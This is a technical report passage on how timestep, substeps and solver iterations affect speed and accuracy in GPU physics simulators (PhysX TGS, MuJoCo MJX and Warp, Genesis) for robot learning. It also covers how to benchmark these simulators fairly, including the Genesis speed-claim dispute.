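*XPBI* (2024), a paper on simulating soft and flowing materials, reports measurements of a similar trade-off. Collision detection and other work done once per timestep took about a third of the total time. The test ran the solver to a fixed accuracy and counted the iterations needed per simulated second. For stiff materials, an intermediate timestep was best, because larger timesteps needed more iterations in total. Very small timesteps also needed more, since every step requires at least one iteration, and the once-per-timestep work made run time rise even faster than the iteration count.

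### How TGS builds substeps into its iterations

PhysX's Temporal Gauss-Seidel solver (TGS) gets much of the benefit of substeps without repeating the whole physics step. In PGS, all the iterations within a step work on the same list of constraints, and the engine moves the bodies only after the last iteration. TGS divides the timestep into as many slices as there are position iterations. In each slice, it goes through all the constraints once and immediately moves the bodies forward by that slice of time, so the next iteration works with the updated gaps and joint positions.

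Makoviychuk and colleagues explain that after each iteration, the TGS solver multiplies each body's velocity by dt/N, where N is the number of iterations, and adds the result to a running total of how far that body has moved. It uses this total to update the error in each constraint. They say an iteration takes almost the same time as one in an ordinary Gauss-Seidel solver. NVIDIA now says a TGS iteration is generally a little slower, partly because TGS solves friction in every iteration, whereas PGS by default does so only in the last three position iterations.

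Under TGS, extra iterations and extra substeps have partly the same effect. With a timestep of 0.005 s and four position iterations, each slice lasts 1.25 ms. Halving the timestep or doubling the iterations shortens each slice to 0.625 ms, but doubling the iterations takes less time, as the quadruped timings showed. *Simulation Tuning* similarly states that with PGS, substeps improve the simulation much more than iterations do but take much longer, while with TGS, the two have more similar effects on convergence and iterations still take much less time.

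A user who wants better convergence from TGS should therefore try more position iterations before a shorter timestep. The two are not fully interchangeable, because some parts of the calculation still happen only once per physics step:

- The engine looks for new contacts only at the start of the step.
- By default, it applies gravity and other external forces only at the start. A motor-driven joint that is holding a load still can then report a velocity that isn't zero, which a policy may receive as an observation. A PhysX setting applies these forces in every TGS iteration instead, and NVIDIA's manual shows that this removes the error in a simple example.
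- For robots represented by joint angles, the engine computes Coriolis forces, which arise when linked parts rotate and move at once, only before the solver starts.
- Controllers that run outside the engine, such as the motor network that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal, update only between physics steps.

### What velocity iterations do

If the user asks for velocity iterations, PhysX runs them at the end of each step to remove speed that the position iterations add by design. Under TGS, adding velocity iterations doesn't shorten the time slices.

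The engine moves the bodies at the speeds that the position iterations produce. Velocity iterations then solve the contacts again without the correction for overlap, and the engine carries the resulting velocity into the next step. The velocity that PhysX reports for a body can therefore differ from the distance it moved divided by the timestep. Catto uses a similar technique in Box2D, which he calls relaxation, and found that it takes a lot of compute but is very effective.

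NVIDIA's advice on how many velocity iterations to use has varied. The PhysX manual recommends one by default but adds that TGS often needs none, because errors stay small when the time slices are short. *Simulation Tuning* recommends zero for TGS and warns that velocity iterations can slow convergence and make the simulation less stiff. However, *PxSolverType* warns that TGS can add more energy than PGS when it corrects joint and contact errors. A policy might learn to use that energy, so zero is a reasonable starting point only if the user checks for added energy.

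Old configuration files can behave differently in PhysX 5.3 and later. Before 5.3, TGS silently converted any velocity iterations beyond four into position iterations. In the example from NVIDIA's *Migrating From PhysX SDK 5.2 to 5.3*, setting both to 10 gave 16 position and 4 velocity iterations. Newer versions run 10 of each. The total is the same, but TGS divides the timestep into 10 slices instead of 16, so each slice is 60% longer.

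It is also hard to limit extra iterations to one object. PhysX lets users set iteration counts for each body, but it solves connected bodies as a group and applies the highest count in the group to all of them. On a GPU, PhysX merges the whole scene into a single group, so raising the count for one small gripper part can raise it for every robot in every environment. Isaac Lab, which uses TGS by default, lets users cap the counts across the whole scene (NVIDIA's *PhysX Configuration* describes the setting).

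### Where smaller steps stop helping

An engine that detects collisions once and then runs many substeps or TGS iterations can miss some, because a body can reach a surface that wasn't on the contact list. Macklin and colleagues leave such a collision to be detected in the next frame, and a contact margin makes misses rarer. Isaac Gym's default margin is 2 cm per shape, or 4 cm between two shapes. Bodies approaching each other at more than 2.4 m/s can cross that distance in a step of 1/60 s. More iterations can't help, since the solver doesn't have the missing contact, but a shorter physics step or a larger margin can.

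Shorter timesteps can push overlapping bodies apart too fast, because the speed needed to remove an overlap in one step rises as the step gets shorter. A 1 cm overlap requires 0.6 m/s with a timestep of 1/60 s, and 60 m/s if the engine divides that timestep into 100 substeps. Macklin and colleagues cap the separating speed, as PhysX does. *Simulation Tuning* gives the default PhysX cap as 100 m/s in one place and 5 m/s in another, so it is safer to set the cap explicitly.

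With very small substeps, rounding can stop a body from moving. GPU simulators usually store positions as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Near 10 m, adjacent values are about one thousandth of a millimetre apart. With 100 substeps per 1/60 s, a body released from rest at that height should fall about a quarter of that distance in the first substep, so the change in position rounds to zero. XPBD calculates velocity from that change, so the velocity is also zero and the body never starts to fall.

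Catto encountered this in his XPBD solver, where objects far from the origin floated. He fixed it by storing each body's movement during the timestep as a separate small number and adding it to the position only at the end. The running total in TGS may give similar protection within a step. Horizontal motion can also be affected if a simulator places thousands of robots on one large floor. At 200 m from the origin with 1 ms steps, a 32-bit position doesn't change at speeds below about 8 mm/s, which could hide a slowly slipping foot. Macklin and colleagues suggest 64-bit numbers for very high substep counts, though these are much slower on most GPUs.

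Velocity errors shrink only in proportion to the timestep, so smaller steps help less with forces that depend on velocity, such as damping. For very viscous materials, Macklin and colleagues recommend a separate, more accurate solve for the velocities. Their integration method also removes some energy artificially, and it removes less when the steps are shorter. In the cloth test, the version with substeps kept more of its energy and moved more freely. A robot simulated with a similar method may therefore wobble more with smaller steps, even though the physics is more accurate, and the user may need to add realistic joint damping.

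### Later tests with rigid contact

Catto's comparison supports using substeps for rigid bodies, at least in games. He ran all eight solvers on difficult scenes with large mass ratios, deep overlaps and tall stacks, at 60 steps per second and with four main iterations or substeps. He chose a solver with substeps, warm starting and relaxation for version 3 of Box2D. With the same nominal settings, basic PGS goes through all the constraints 6 times and the chosen solver 10 times, so he suggests giving PGS eight iterations against four substeps for a fairer comparison. The comparison relies on videos rather than measured errors, and it doesn't isolate the effect of substeps from the other improvements.

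In *The Impact of Time Step Frequency on the Realism of Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Ta, Dinkel and colleagues simulated an arm picking up small electronic parts in Isaac Sim with the TGS solver. They compared each part's path with a reference run at 360 steps per second. For a part with a volume of 178 mm³, the simulation was accurate at 165 and 180 steps per second but not at 120, 130 or 145. Larger versions of the same part needed fewer steps per second. In this task, the default number of TGS iterations did not make up for too long a timestep.

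The run time rose from 10.5 s at 120 steps per second to 18.5 s at 180, or 76% more time for 50% more steps. But 165 steps per second took slightly less time than 145, so something other than the number of physics steps must have affected the run time. Ta and colleagues didn't vary the iteration count, so their experiment doesn't show whether more iterations at 120 steps per second would have worked as well in less time.

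All of these results concern solvers that have fast iterations but converge slowly. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares how long PGS and several other kinds of solver take to reach a fixed accuracy on robot motions. Newton-type methods needed only a few iterations, but each one took longer. When the solvers started from scratch, the fast iterations of PGS made it more efficient than some of the more sophisticated methods, while solvers that treat all contacts together did better on ill-conditioned problems, such as those with large mass ratios. MuJoCo's Newton solver often needs only one iteration, so a smaller timestep removes little solver error and mainly helps by making integration more accurate and detecting contacts earlier.

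## Solver iteration costs in MuJoCo XLA and MuJoCo Warp

MuJoCo's Newton solver often needs only a few iterations, so it can run far fewer than the limit the user sets. The time saved differs between MJX-JAX and MuJoCo Warp.

### Contact as an optimization problem

MuJoCo defines contact forces through a convex optimization problem, which has one lowest point and no false ones where a solver could get stuck. The idea comes from Gauss's principle of least constraint: contacts and joint limits change the robot's acceleration as little as possible from what it would be without them. The solver finds the acceleration a that minimizes

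cost = ½ (a − a₀)ᵀ M (a − a₀) + s(J a − a_ref)

a₀ is the acceleration without constraints, and M is the inertia matrix, which gives heavier parts more weight. J converts joint accelerations into accelerations at the contacts. The target a_ref comes from a virtual spring and damper that push overlapping surfaces apart. In the simplest case, the penalty s is zero for a contact that meets its target and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall.

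Suppose a 1 kg block just touches the floor, with a target acceleration of zero and a contact weight of 9. Without the floor, it would accelerate at −9.81 m/s². While the contact is active, the cost is ½(a + 9.81)² + ½ × 9 × a², which is lowest at a = −0.98 m/s², so the block still sinks slightly. As it sinks, the virtual spring raises the target acceleration. When the target reaches 1.09 m/s², the contact supports the block's whole weight.

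The small overlap that remains and the slow slip at loaded contacts are both part of MuJoCo's soft contact model, so more solver iterations will not remove them. The CPU engine has an optional extra pass that suppresses the slip, but MuJoCo's documentation lists this pass as unsupported in MJX-Warp.

### What one iteration does

In the MJX-JAX solver code from MuJoCo (2023), the program picks a first search direction and then repeats four operations:

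1. The line search decides how far to move along the current direction.
2. The solver works out which constraints are now active, and updates their forces and the total cost.
3. It computes the gradient, the slope of the cost at the new point.
4. It uses the gradient to choose the next direction.

The Newton and conjugate-gradient (CG) solvers differ in the last operation. Newton builds the Hessian, a matrix that describes the cost function's curvature, from the inertia matrix and the active constraints. It then factorizes the Hessian and solves for the search direction toward the minimum. CG solves a system with the inertia matrix alone and adds part of the previous search direction.

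A line-search iteration takes much less computation than a solver iteration. The code keeps an interval of possible step lengths, evaluates the objective function and its slope at three new lengths, and narrows the interval. It has already computed how each constraint changes along the search direction, so each evaluation is mostly a sum over constraints.

The table shows how the amount of arithmetic grows for dense matrices. A constraint row is one scalar constraint, and an ordinary frictional contact adds three or four rows.

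| Operation | Solver | Work grows with | If degrees of freedom and rows both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the Hessian | Newton | rows × degrees of freedom² | 8 times |
| Factorizing the Hessian | Newton | degrees of freedom³ | 8 times |
| Multiplying by J | Both | rows × degrees of freedom | 4 times |
| Solving with the factorized inertia matrix | CG | degrees of freedom² | 4 times |
| One line-search evaluation | Both | rows | 2 times |

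A quadruped with 12 joints has 18 degrees of freedom, because its body can also move and rotate freely. Four feet on the floor add about 16 rows. Building the Hessian then takes roughly 16 × 18², or 5,200, multiplications per robot, while a line-search evaluation handles 16 rows. The difference in time is smaller than the difference in these counts, because a GPU does much of the matrix work in parallel but must run line-search iterations one after another.

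MJX-JAX's Newton solver does extra computation for elliptic friction cones, which represent friction limits more accurately than the pyramidal approximation. The extra computation includes multiplying by a square matrix that covers all the constraint rows, so doubling only the number of rows can quadruple that part of the work.

For large scenes, the growth in solver computation with degrees of freedom matters most. MuJoCo still lists single mechanisms with more than about 60 degrees of freedom as a performance problem for MuJoCo Warp. If most of a scene is at rest, the newer compact solver option leaves resting objects out of the Newton calculation. In a scene with 136 degrees of freedom, 64 of them active, this would cut the arithmetic for a dense factorization by a factor of about 9.6.

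MuJoCo's developers recommend Newton for MJX-JAX on GPUs but consider CG the better choice on TPUs. Using sparse matrices can make Newton two to three times faster on TPUs.

### Why Newton often needs only one iteration

Newton's method finds the lowest point of a quadratic function in one step. In the block example, the slope at −9.81 m/s² is −88.3 and the curvature is 10, so the step is 88.3/10 = 8.83 m/s², which reaches the solution exactly.

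With pyramidal friction cones, the solver's objective is piecewise quadratic. If the same constraints stay active from the starting point to the solution, Newton's method needs only one iteration, however many contacts there are. For two boxes resting in a stack, it computes both contact forces together, even if the upper box is 100 times heavier. On that problem, the Gauss-Seidel solver in the previous section still had 37% of the original speed left after 100 passes.

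The solver needs more iterations when the set of active constraints changes. For example, if a robot pushes down on one end of a plank, the other end may lift off. The first Newton step treats the lifting contact as a spring that can pull as well as push, and a later iteration has to drop that contact. Elliptic cones add square-root terms to the objective, so the solver may need more than one iteration even if the contacts stay the same.

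CG lacks the Hessian's information about curvature, so even for a single quadratic piece it can need as many iterations as there are degrees of freedom. CG iteration counts also don't transfer reliably between versions of MuJoCo, because the main engine has switched to a newer formula for combining directions while the MJX-JAX code uses the older one. The newer formula improves convergence, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog*.

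### Where the limits cost time in MJX-JAX

MuJoCo's developers say the two iteration limits are key to MJX-JAX's performance and therefore advise setting them as low as stability allows. The source code shows that these limits affect performance mainly because of the line search.

The outer loop ends when the objective barely improves, the gradient is small enough, or the solver reaches its iteration limit. JAX compiles this loop into a single operation shared by all the robots in a batch, so it runs until the last robot has finished. In every pass, the GPU still calculates updates for robots that have already finished, but it discards those updates and keeps the earlier results.

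The line search always runs for the maximum number of iterations. Once it has found a good step length for a robot, the code is supposed to skip the remaining iterations. But JAX converts this conditional into a selection when it processes a batch, so the GPU computes each remaining iteration anyway and then keeps the earlier result. If the limit is 20 and the search finds a step length for all 4,096 robots after three iterations, the GPU still spends time on the other 17.

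The solver time per physics step in MJX-JAX is therefore roughly

solver time = k × (h + L × t)

where k is the number of iterations that the slowest robot needs, L is the line-search limit, t is the time for one line-search iteration, and h covers everything else in a solver iteration. As an illustration, suppose h is 0.1 ms and t is 0.01 ms. A line-search limit of 20 gives 0.3 ms per solver iteration, and a limit of 5 gives 0.15 ms. The lower limit halves the solver time without changing the number of solver iterations.

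Going from one solver iteration to two can add more time than any later increase. The program computes one direction before the loop and another at the end of each iteration, so two Newton iterations build three Hessians. With a limit of one iteration, the code skips the loop and its exit tests, and nothing uses the final direction, so the compiler can leave out the second Hessian.

A simulation can be stable even when its solver is not close to converged. MuJoCo's CPU engine can check convergence with fwdinv, which works backwards from the computed motion to the forces and records any mismatch. A user could replay states from an MJX-JAX run in the CPU engine with the same solver settings to see whether the mismatch grows at landings or during grasps.

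### Early exit in MuJoCo Warp

MuJoCo Warp can exit the solver loop once every world, its term for a simulated copy, has converged. The iteration limits are therefore mainly a safety cap, and MuJoCo's developers say these limits affect performance less than in MJX-JAX. If the slowest world needs three iterations, the solver should take about the same time with a limit of 10 as with a limit of 100.

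Genesis works similarly. Its *Rigid constraint model* describes the same form of Hessian and gives Newton as the default solver. Its *rigid solver* explains that the iteration limit matters only on hard steps, because the solver exits early on the others.

Users normally record a MuJoCo Warp step as a CUDA graph, but an ordinary graph replays a fixed sequence of kernels. Early exit needs a loop of variable length, which requires a conditional graph and CUDA 12.4 or later, according to NVIDIA's *warp.capture_while*. MuJoCo Warp's graph_conditional option controls this. If it is off, a recorded graph probably has to contain the maximum number of iterations, so the iteration limit would again determine the run time.

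MuJoCo's tuning guides give no timings for different iteration limits, so users have to time them on their own scenes. They may need to record a new CUDA graph after each change, because the old graph can keep using the old limit, which would make the setting appear to have no effect.

### The slowest world sets the pace

Suppose that at each physics step most worlds converge in two iterations, but one in 1,000 needs eight. A batch of 4,096 worlds then has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶) of containing at least one world that needs eight. The batch therefore runs 7.9 iterations on average, although the average world needs only 2.006.

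| Share of worlds that need extra iterations | 512 worlds | 4,096 worlds | 16,384 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 4% | 15% |

The percentages are the chance that a batch contains at least one hard case at a given step, assuming the worlds are independent. Early in training, many robots start at the same moment and may land within a few steps of each other, which would concentrate the hard cases in fewer steps.

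Larger batches make the problem worse. With one hard case per 1,000 worlds, the average number of iterations rises from 4.4 with 512 worlds to 7.9 with 4,096, so adding environments increases throughput less than a user would expect.

The quadruped example in the earlier sections had 0.75 ms of fixed work per physics step and 0.25 ms per solver iteration. At those timings, a step would take 1.25 ms with two iterations and 2.7 ms with 7.9. This assumes that finished worlds take as long as unfinished ones, as they do in MJX-JAX. The MuJoCo Warp documentation describes an exit only after all worlds have converged, and doesn't specify whether finished worlds skip the remaining work. Even if they do, the GPU has to launch each iteration's kernels and wait for the last world. The extra time per iteration would then be between the launch overhead and the full 0.25 ms.

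Limiting the solver to four iterations would reduce the compute time per step to about 1.7 ms, but about four of the 4,096 worlds would stop before converging at each step. A 20-second episode with a timestep of 0.005 s has 4,000 physics steps, so each robot would have about four unconverged steps per episode. These would probably occur during hard landings or jammed grasps, where an inaccurate contact force can change the motion a lot. The effect on a trained policy depends on whether the policy can cause these events.

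Hard contacts can also prolong the solve for unrelated contacts in the same scene. If a robot grasps one object while another slides across the floor far away, the two groups of contacts don't affect each other, but a solver that handles them together runs until the harder group converges. MuJoCo's CPU engine can split the scene into independent groups, called islands, and solve each separately.

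### Buffer sizes come first

MuJoCo's developers advise MuJoCo Warp users to tune the buffer sizes before the iteration limits. The program allocates buffers for contacts and constraint rows in advance, and larger buffers increase both memory use and computing time. Early exit does not reduce this overhead.

The two main settings work differently:

- **nconmax** is the expected number of contacts per world. The worlds share the total, so with 4,096 worlds and a setting of 16, there is room for 65,536 contacts. One world can have 30 if others have fewer. The related setting naconmax specifies the total directly.
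- **njmax** is a strict limit on constraint rows in each world. An ordinary frictional contact takes four rows with a pyramidal cone, so a limit of 64 leaves room for 16 contacts, or fewer if some joints are at their limits. An elliptic cone takes three rows.

In MuJoCo's test scene with two arms and a cluttered table, a dense constraint matrix takes about 408 MB of memory for 2,048 worlds and an njmax of 384. The sparse version that MuJoCo Warp now supports needs about 84 MB.

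Buffers that are too small can do more damage than a low iteration limit. Isaac Lab's *MJWarp Solver* warns that a low njmax can lead to missing constraints, and a foot can sink into the floor if its contact is missing. MuJoCo's documentation describes behaviour after an overflow as undefined.

MuJoCo's benchmark tool, mjwarp-testspeed, can print the number of contacts and constraints at every step, and by default it stops with an error if a buffer overflows. It is best to repeat this test with a trained policy, since contacts can increase during training. Overflow warnings can severely slow the simulation during training if many worlds print them at once. Users can turn the warnings off and check the program's overflow record periodically instead, for example when episodes reset.

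MJX-JAX has a related cost because its arrays have a fixed size. The code multiplies inactive constraint rows by zero but still includes them in the matrix calculations. Its run time therefore depends on how many contacts could occur, even when few do. Listing only the pairs of shapes that need collision detection can greatly improve performance. An experimental setting, max_contact_points, also caps how many contacts reach the solver.

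### Parallel line search

MuJoCo Warp's ls_parallel option makes the line search try many step lengths at once instead of one after another. Isaac Lab's guide describes it as faster but somewhat less stable, and recommends raising the line-search limit by about 50% to compensate.

A sequential search can use its trials more efficiently. Ten successive halvings narrow an interval by a factor of about 1,000, while ten simultaneous trials only divide it into about ten parts. The lost precision matters little when the active constraints stay the same, because the correct Newton step length is then exactly 1. It matters more when contacts form or break along the step. With ls_parallel on, the solver also runs as many trials as the line-search limit allows, even where a sequential search would have stopped sooner, and all of them take up GPU capacity.

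Not every version has the option. MuJoCo listed it in earlier MuJoCo Warp documentation, along with a minimum step length, but no longer includes it in the current list of options. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab_newton.physics.mjwarp_manager_cfg* still includes it, turned off by default. Users should check that their installed version of MuJoCo Warp still applies the setting before relying on it for a speedup.

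### Tolerance and warm starts

The solver's tolerance determines when it counts as converged. MuJoCo's CPU engine normally uses double precision, but MuJoCo Warp uses single precision, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. If the solver's objective value is close to 1, an improvement of 10⁻⁸ is too small to register, and a solver that aimed for it could waste iterations on rounding errors. MuJoCo Warp therefore raises any tolerance below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶. The Newton physics engine's default tolerance is MuJoCo's usual 10⁻⁸, which in practice acts as 10⁻⁶.

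Because of this floor, neither a higher iteration limit nor a stricter tolerance changes the result on a GPU once all worlds meet the tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A closer check requires rerunning the policy in the CPU engine with double precision.

The implementations warm-start the solver differently. MuJoCo's CPU engine and MJX-JAX evaluate the solver's objective at the previous acceleration and at the unconstrained acceleration, then start from whichever gives the lower value. MuJoCo Warp always starts from the previous acceleration. This works well for a foot that stays on the ground, but it may add iterations just after a foot lifts off, because the previous acceleration still reflects a contact force that no longer exists.

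The CPU engine can also verify that a warm start is good enough and skip the solver completely, including the Hessian. MJX-JAX builds the first Hessian before it tests for convergence, so it computes at least one Hessian at every physics step, even when the robot is standing still.

### Halving the timestep repeats the rest of the step

With a shorter timestep, warm starts usually begin closer to the solution, so early exit can save some iterations. But early exit doesn't reduce the fixed work in each physics step, which in MuJoCo includes recomputing the inertia matrix and the contact matrix J.

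Suppose the quadruped's solver needs four iterations per step at 0.005 s and only two at 0.0025 s. The total number of iterations stays the same, but the fixed work doubles. With the same illustrative timings, the physics time for each 0.005 s of simulated motion rises 43%, from 1.75 ms to 2.5 ms. If the solver already needs only one iteration at the longer timestep, halving the timestep can't reduce the iterations per step, and the time doubles from 1.0 ms to 2.0 ms.

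Raising the iteration limit in MuJoCo Warp adds time only at steps where at least one world would otherwise reach the limit before converging. A higher limit is therefore a better first test than a shorter timestep for a user who suspects solver error.

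## Measuring the slowdown and reading published benchmarks

Timed runs show the real slowdown from finer physics if only the physics setting changes between them. But a smaller timestep can also change how often the policy acts, how much simulated time the benchmark covers, and what the reported number means. Published benchmarks have the same problems, and very few vary the timestep or solver iterations.

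### A fair measurement

Suppose a user wants to know how much the quadruped simulation from the earlier sections would slow down if its timestep were reduced from 0.005 s to 0.0025 s. The simulation currently runs four physics steps per action.

1. Keep the scene, the GPU, the number of robots and the action rate the same. With half the timestep, this means raising the decimation from 4 to 8.
2. Run each setup for a while before starting the clock. The first steps include compiling the GPU code, and MJX-JAX compiles again after certain changes to the model.
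3. Use actions that produce contacts, from either a random or a trained policy.
4. Cover the same amount of simulated time in each run. A benchmark of 1,000 physics steps covers 5 s at the original timestep but only 2.5 s at the shorter one. If the robots start in the air, they then spend more of the second run falling and less of it on the ground.
5. Change one setting at a time, and repeat the original setup at the end. If its speed has changed, something else has changed too, such as the GPU's clock rate.

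In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used much of this procedure to compare seven GPU simulators. They turned off rendering, ran 100 warm-up steps, timed the next 1,000, and repeated each test ten times. In one scene, they gave a Franka robot arm random joint targets and turned on self-collision (contact between the arm's own links) where the simulator supported it.

Random actions produce different contacts from those of a trained policy. Timing the simulation with random actions will therefore probably overestimate the physics time later in training for walking and underestimate it for grasping. Timing it with saved policies from early and late in training gives a more realistic range.

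Three results are worth reporting. The first is control steps per second over all robots, which is the rate at which training receives samples. The second is simulated seconds per wall-clock second. *SoRoMoX* (2026), a paper on simulating soft robots, defines this as

number of copies × simulated time per copy / wall-clock time

If 4,096 robots each complete 10 s of motion in 4 s of wall-clock time, the simulator produces 10,240 robot-seconds of motion per wall-clock second. Readers can use this rate to compare tasks with different action rates.

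The third is the time the policy takes to reach a target return (total reward per episode), and it is the only one of the three that includes changes in learning. Suppose halving the timestep makes each sample take 1.7 times as long, but the policy reaches the target with 20% fewer samples. Training then takes 1.7 × 0.8 = 1.36 times as long.

Time to a target return can vary a lot between training runs, so measuring it takes several runs per setting. Fixing the random seed doesn't always remove this variation. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly simulated a ball rolling into a stack of cubes, with all deliberate randomness turned off. In MuJoCo Warp, the cubes' final positions differed by about 2 cm on average between runs. In Isaac Lab, ManiSkill, Genesis and MJX-JAX, the positions matched to within the reported precision.

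The two policies also need to reach the target under the same physics. Otherwise the policy trained with coarse physics may reach the target sooner by exploiting simulation errors, which would make the finer setting seem slower than it is. Testing saved copies of both policies with the finer setting avoids this.

### Why physics steps per second hides the slowdown

Many benchmarks report physics steps per second, which is misleading for comparing timesteps. In the illustrative timings for the quadruped, each physics step takes 1.75 ms, and observations, rewards and inference add 1 ms per action. With 4,096 robots and no learning updates, those timings give:

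| Timestep | Physics steps per action | Time per control step | Physics steps per second | Control steps per second | Simulated seconds per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 s | 4 | 8 ms | 2.05 million | 512,000 | 10,240 |
| 0.0025 s | 8 | 15 ms | 2.18 million | 273,000 | 5,461 |
| 0.00125 s | 16 | 29 ms | 2.26 million | 141,000 | 2,825 |

Halving the timestep increases physics steps per second by 7% but gives the policy 47% fewer samples per second. Physics steps per second increase because the fixed 1 ms per action is spread over eight physics steps instead of four. A user who looked only at that metric would conclude that the smaller timestep was slightly faster.

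Physics steps per second works for comparing solver iteration counts at a fixed timestep, because every step covers the same simulated time.

The frames per second (FPS) that Genesis prints is the number of requested timesteps per second, summed over all environments, and each timestep counts once no matter how many substeps it has. A timestep of 0.01 s with two substeps involves nearly the same physics as two timesteps of 0.005 s with one substep each, but Genesis prints about twice the FPS for the second setup.

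Default timesteps also differ between simulators. RoboVerse, a framework that can run the same task in several simulators, lists defaults of 1/60 s for Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Newton, 1/100 s for Genesis and 1/500 s for MuJoCo. A million physics steps therefore cover about 16,700 simulated seconds in Isaac Gym and 2,000 in MuJoCo.

### Benchmark tools and timing errors

The MJX package includes a command-line tool, mjx-testspeed, that takes a model file and reports the total simulation time, the steps per second and the realtime factor, which is simulated time divided by wall-clock time. The steps are physics steps, so the realtime factor is the number to compare when the timestep changes. A model file contains no rewards or policy, so the tool measures only the physics. It gives r, the factor by which the physics work grows in the slowdown rule, but f has to come from the training script.

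MuJoCo Warp has a similar tool, mjwarp-testspeed. It can print contacts and constraints at every step, which shows whether two runs had similar contacts. If the run with the finer timestep has many more, the slowdown comes from both the extra contacts and the extra steps.

Software overhead can slow a simulation more than the physics settings do. MuJoCo publishes timings for a humanoid in MJX-Warp with different ways of handling CUDA graphs. The default runs at 2.96 million steps per second. Recording the graph again at every step lowers the rate to 0.80 million, 3.7 times slower with the same physics. This re-recording can happen by accident because JAX sometimes moves its data in memory, and a recorded graph needs fixed locations. A mode that first copies the data to fixed locations runs at 2.67 million steps per second.

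A GPU also runs asynchronously. The CPU queues work and continues, so a timer around a single call may measure only the queuing time. Genesis World warns that its breakdown of a step into physics, sensors and rendering has this problem on a GPU. The program has to wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock. Waiting after every step can roughly halve throughput, so it is better to wait once before the timed run and once at the end.

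Genesis's FPS counter measures the time from the start of one step to the start of the next, so it includes any user code that runs in between. The same scene can therefore show a lower FPS in a training script than in a benchmark script, even though the physics takes the same amount of time.

Genesis also saves compiled code on disk, so the first run of a scene is slower than later ones. For benchmarks, its developers recommend pointing the cache to a temporary folder instead of deleting the normal cache, because deleting it slows later simulations until the cache is rebuilt.

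### What the headline numbers count

Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for training robot hands, along with the simulators they use. He found that four widely quoted throughput figures each measure something different.

| Simulator | Reported rate per second | Setup | What the timing includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 150,000 | Shadow Hand, 16,384 environments, one A100 | Physics, observations and rewards |
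| Orbit | 125,000 | One RTX 3090, number of environments not given | Physics only |
| ManiSkill | Over 30,000 | One RTX 4090, number of environments not given | Physics and camera images, but no rewards |
| Isaac Lab | Over 900,000 | Arm and hand, 16,384 environments, eight RTX Pro 6000s | Full training, including learning updates |

The Isaac Lab figure is six times the Isaac Gym figure, but it comes from eight GPUs. Per GPU, it is about 112,500, which is lower than the Isaac Gym figure. The Isaac Lab figure also includes learning and comes from a different task, so none of these comparisons shows which simulator has faster physics.

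The number of physics steps per sample can differ even for the same hand in the same simulator. Isaac Gym's Shadow Hand has a physics timestep of 1/120 s. The standard task has a control step of 1/60 s, or two physics steps per action. A variant based on an earlier OpenAI experiment has a control step of 1/20 s, or six physics steps per action.

According to Abuelsamen, a reader can interpret a throughput figure only if it comes with the number of environments, the GPU, the timesteps, the solver iterations, and whether the timing includes rendering and learning. Almost no papers report all of these. Of the 47 methods he surveyed that name a GPU simulator, 19 give no number of environments. The Isaac Lab paper gives no timestep, decimation or iteration count for any task.

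The training speeds in *MuJoCo Playground* seem the most cleanly reported, since they come from one GPU and five random seeds. Training is about six times slower on a task in which a hand turns an object than on one in which a gripper pushes an object. But Playground sets the timestep, solver iterations, line-search iterations and contact limits separately for each task, so some of the difference may come from these settings.

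A benchmark also needs to name the physics engine, because Isaac Lab can run on more than one.

### The Genesis dispute

The best-known dispute about simulator speed was largely about settings. When Genesis came out in December 2024, its developers announced 43 million FPS for a Franka arm on one RTX 4090, or 430,000 times faster than real time. They also said Genesis was 10 to 80 times faster than existing GPU simulators such as Isaac Gym and MJX.

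The 43 million steps per second is a total over 30,000 arms. Each arm ran at about 1,433 steps per second with a timestep of 0.01 s, or about 14 times real time, and each step of the whole batch took about 0.7 ms. Adding up steps across parallel copies is normal for reinforcement learning.

The larger problem was that the arm wasn't moving. Genesis's developers later confirmed that the release figure came from a static test. An arm that holds still and touches nothing gives the constraint solver almost no work. A Hacker News commenter also noticed the setting "hibernation = True" in small print in the release's speed-comparison video. Based on the code, this setting appeared to skip parts of the scene that had come to rest.

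Stone Tao, first author of the ManiSkill paper, published a rebuttal that month, originally titled *The new hyped Genesis simulator is up to 10x slower, not 10-80x faster*. He raised the number of substeps from one, made the arm move and turned on self-collision. With these changes, he measured 0.29 million FPS, about 1/150 of the headline figure.

In a comment on Hacker News, Tao wrote that the developers had probably tested the same scenes in each simulator. But he objected that a simulator's speed at low accuracy, with an arm that doesn't move or touch anything, is of no use to people who train robots, because the simulator runs much slower in a real task. He pointed out that the original Isaac Gym tests all involved multiple contacts.

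Genesis's developers replied in January 2025 with a long set of benchmarks, including moving arms, walking robots and grasping. Tao then updated his post to say that his figures no longer held, and cited the reply's new figures of 43 million FPS with self-collision on and 27 million with random actions. By these figures, self-collision barely affects the arm's simulation speed, and random motion makes the simulation about 1.6 times slower.

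Genesis itself also changed between the two tests. Version 0.2.1 came out on 8 January, a day before the reply, and its release notes list fixes for several problems in collision detection.

Tao's figure of 0.29 million reflects three changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the slowdown from substeps, but the later figures allow a rough check. Each substep repeats the rigid-body step, so going from one substep to four should make the simulation at most about four times slower. If motion accounts for a factor of 1.6 and self-collision for almost nothing, a factor of about 93 remains, far more than four substeps should cause. It seems more likely that most of the slowdown came from problems in the December version or from some other difference between the tests. Testing each change separately in the same version would separate the effects.

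Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Tao develops a competing simulator. The correction still supports part of his original point. Random motion alone reduced the headline figure by 37%, and an arm moving through empty air is still much easier to simulate than one that grasps objects.

Genesis was also faster in the reply's grasping tests, though by less than the top of the advertised range. Simulately's *Genesis*, a community wiki page, summarizes the result as up to 8.8 times faster than ManiSkill when a gripper holds an object and follows a path. The Genesis documentation still claims a speedup of 10 to 80 times, with no compromise in accuracy.

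### Comparing simulators with matched settings

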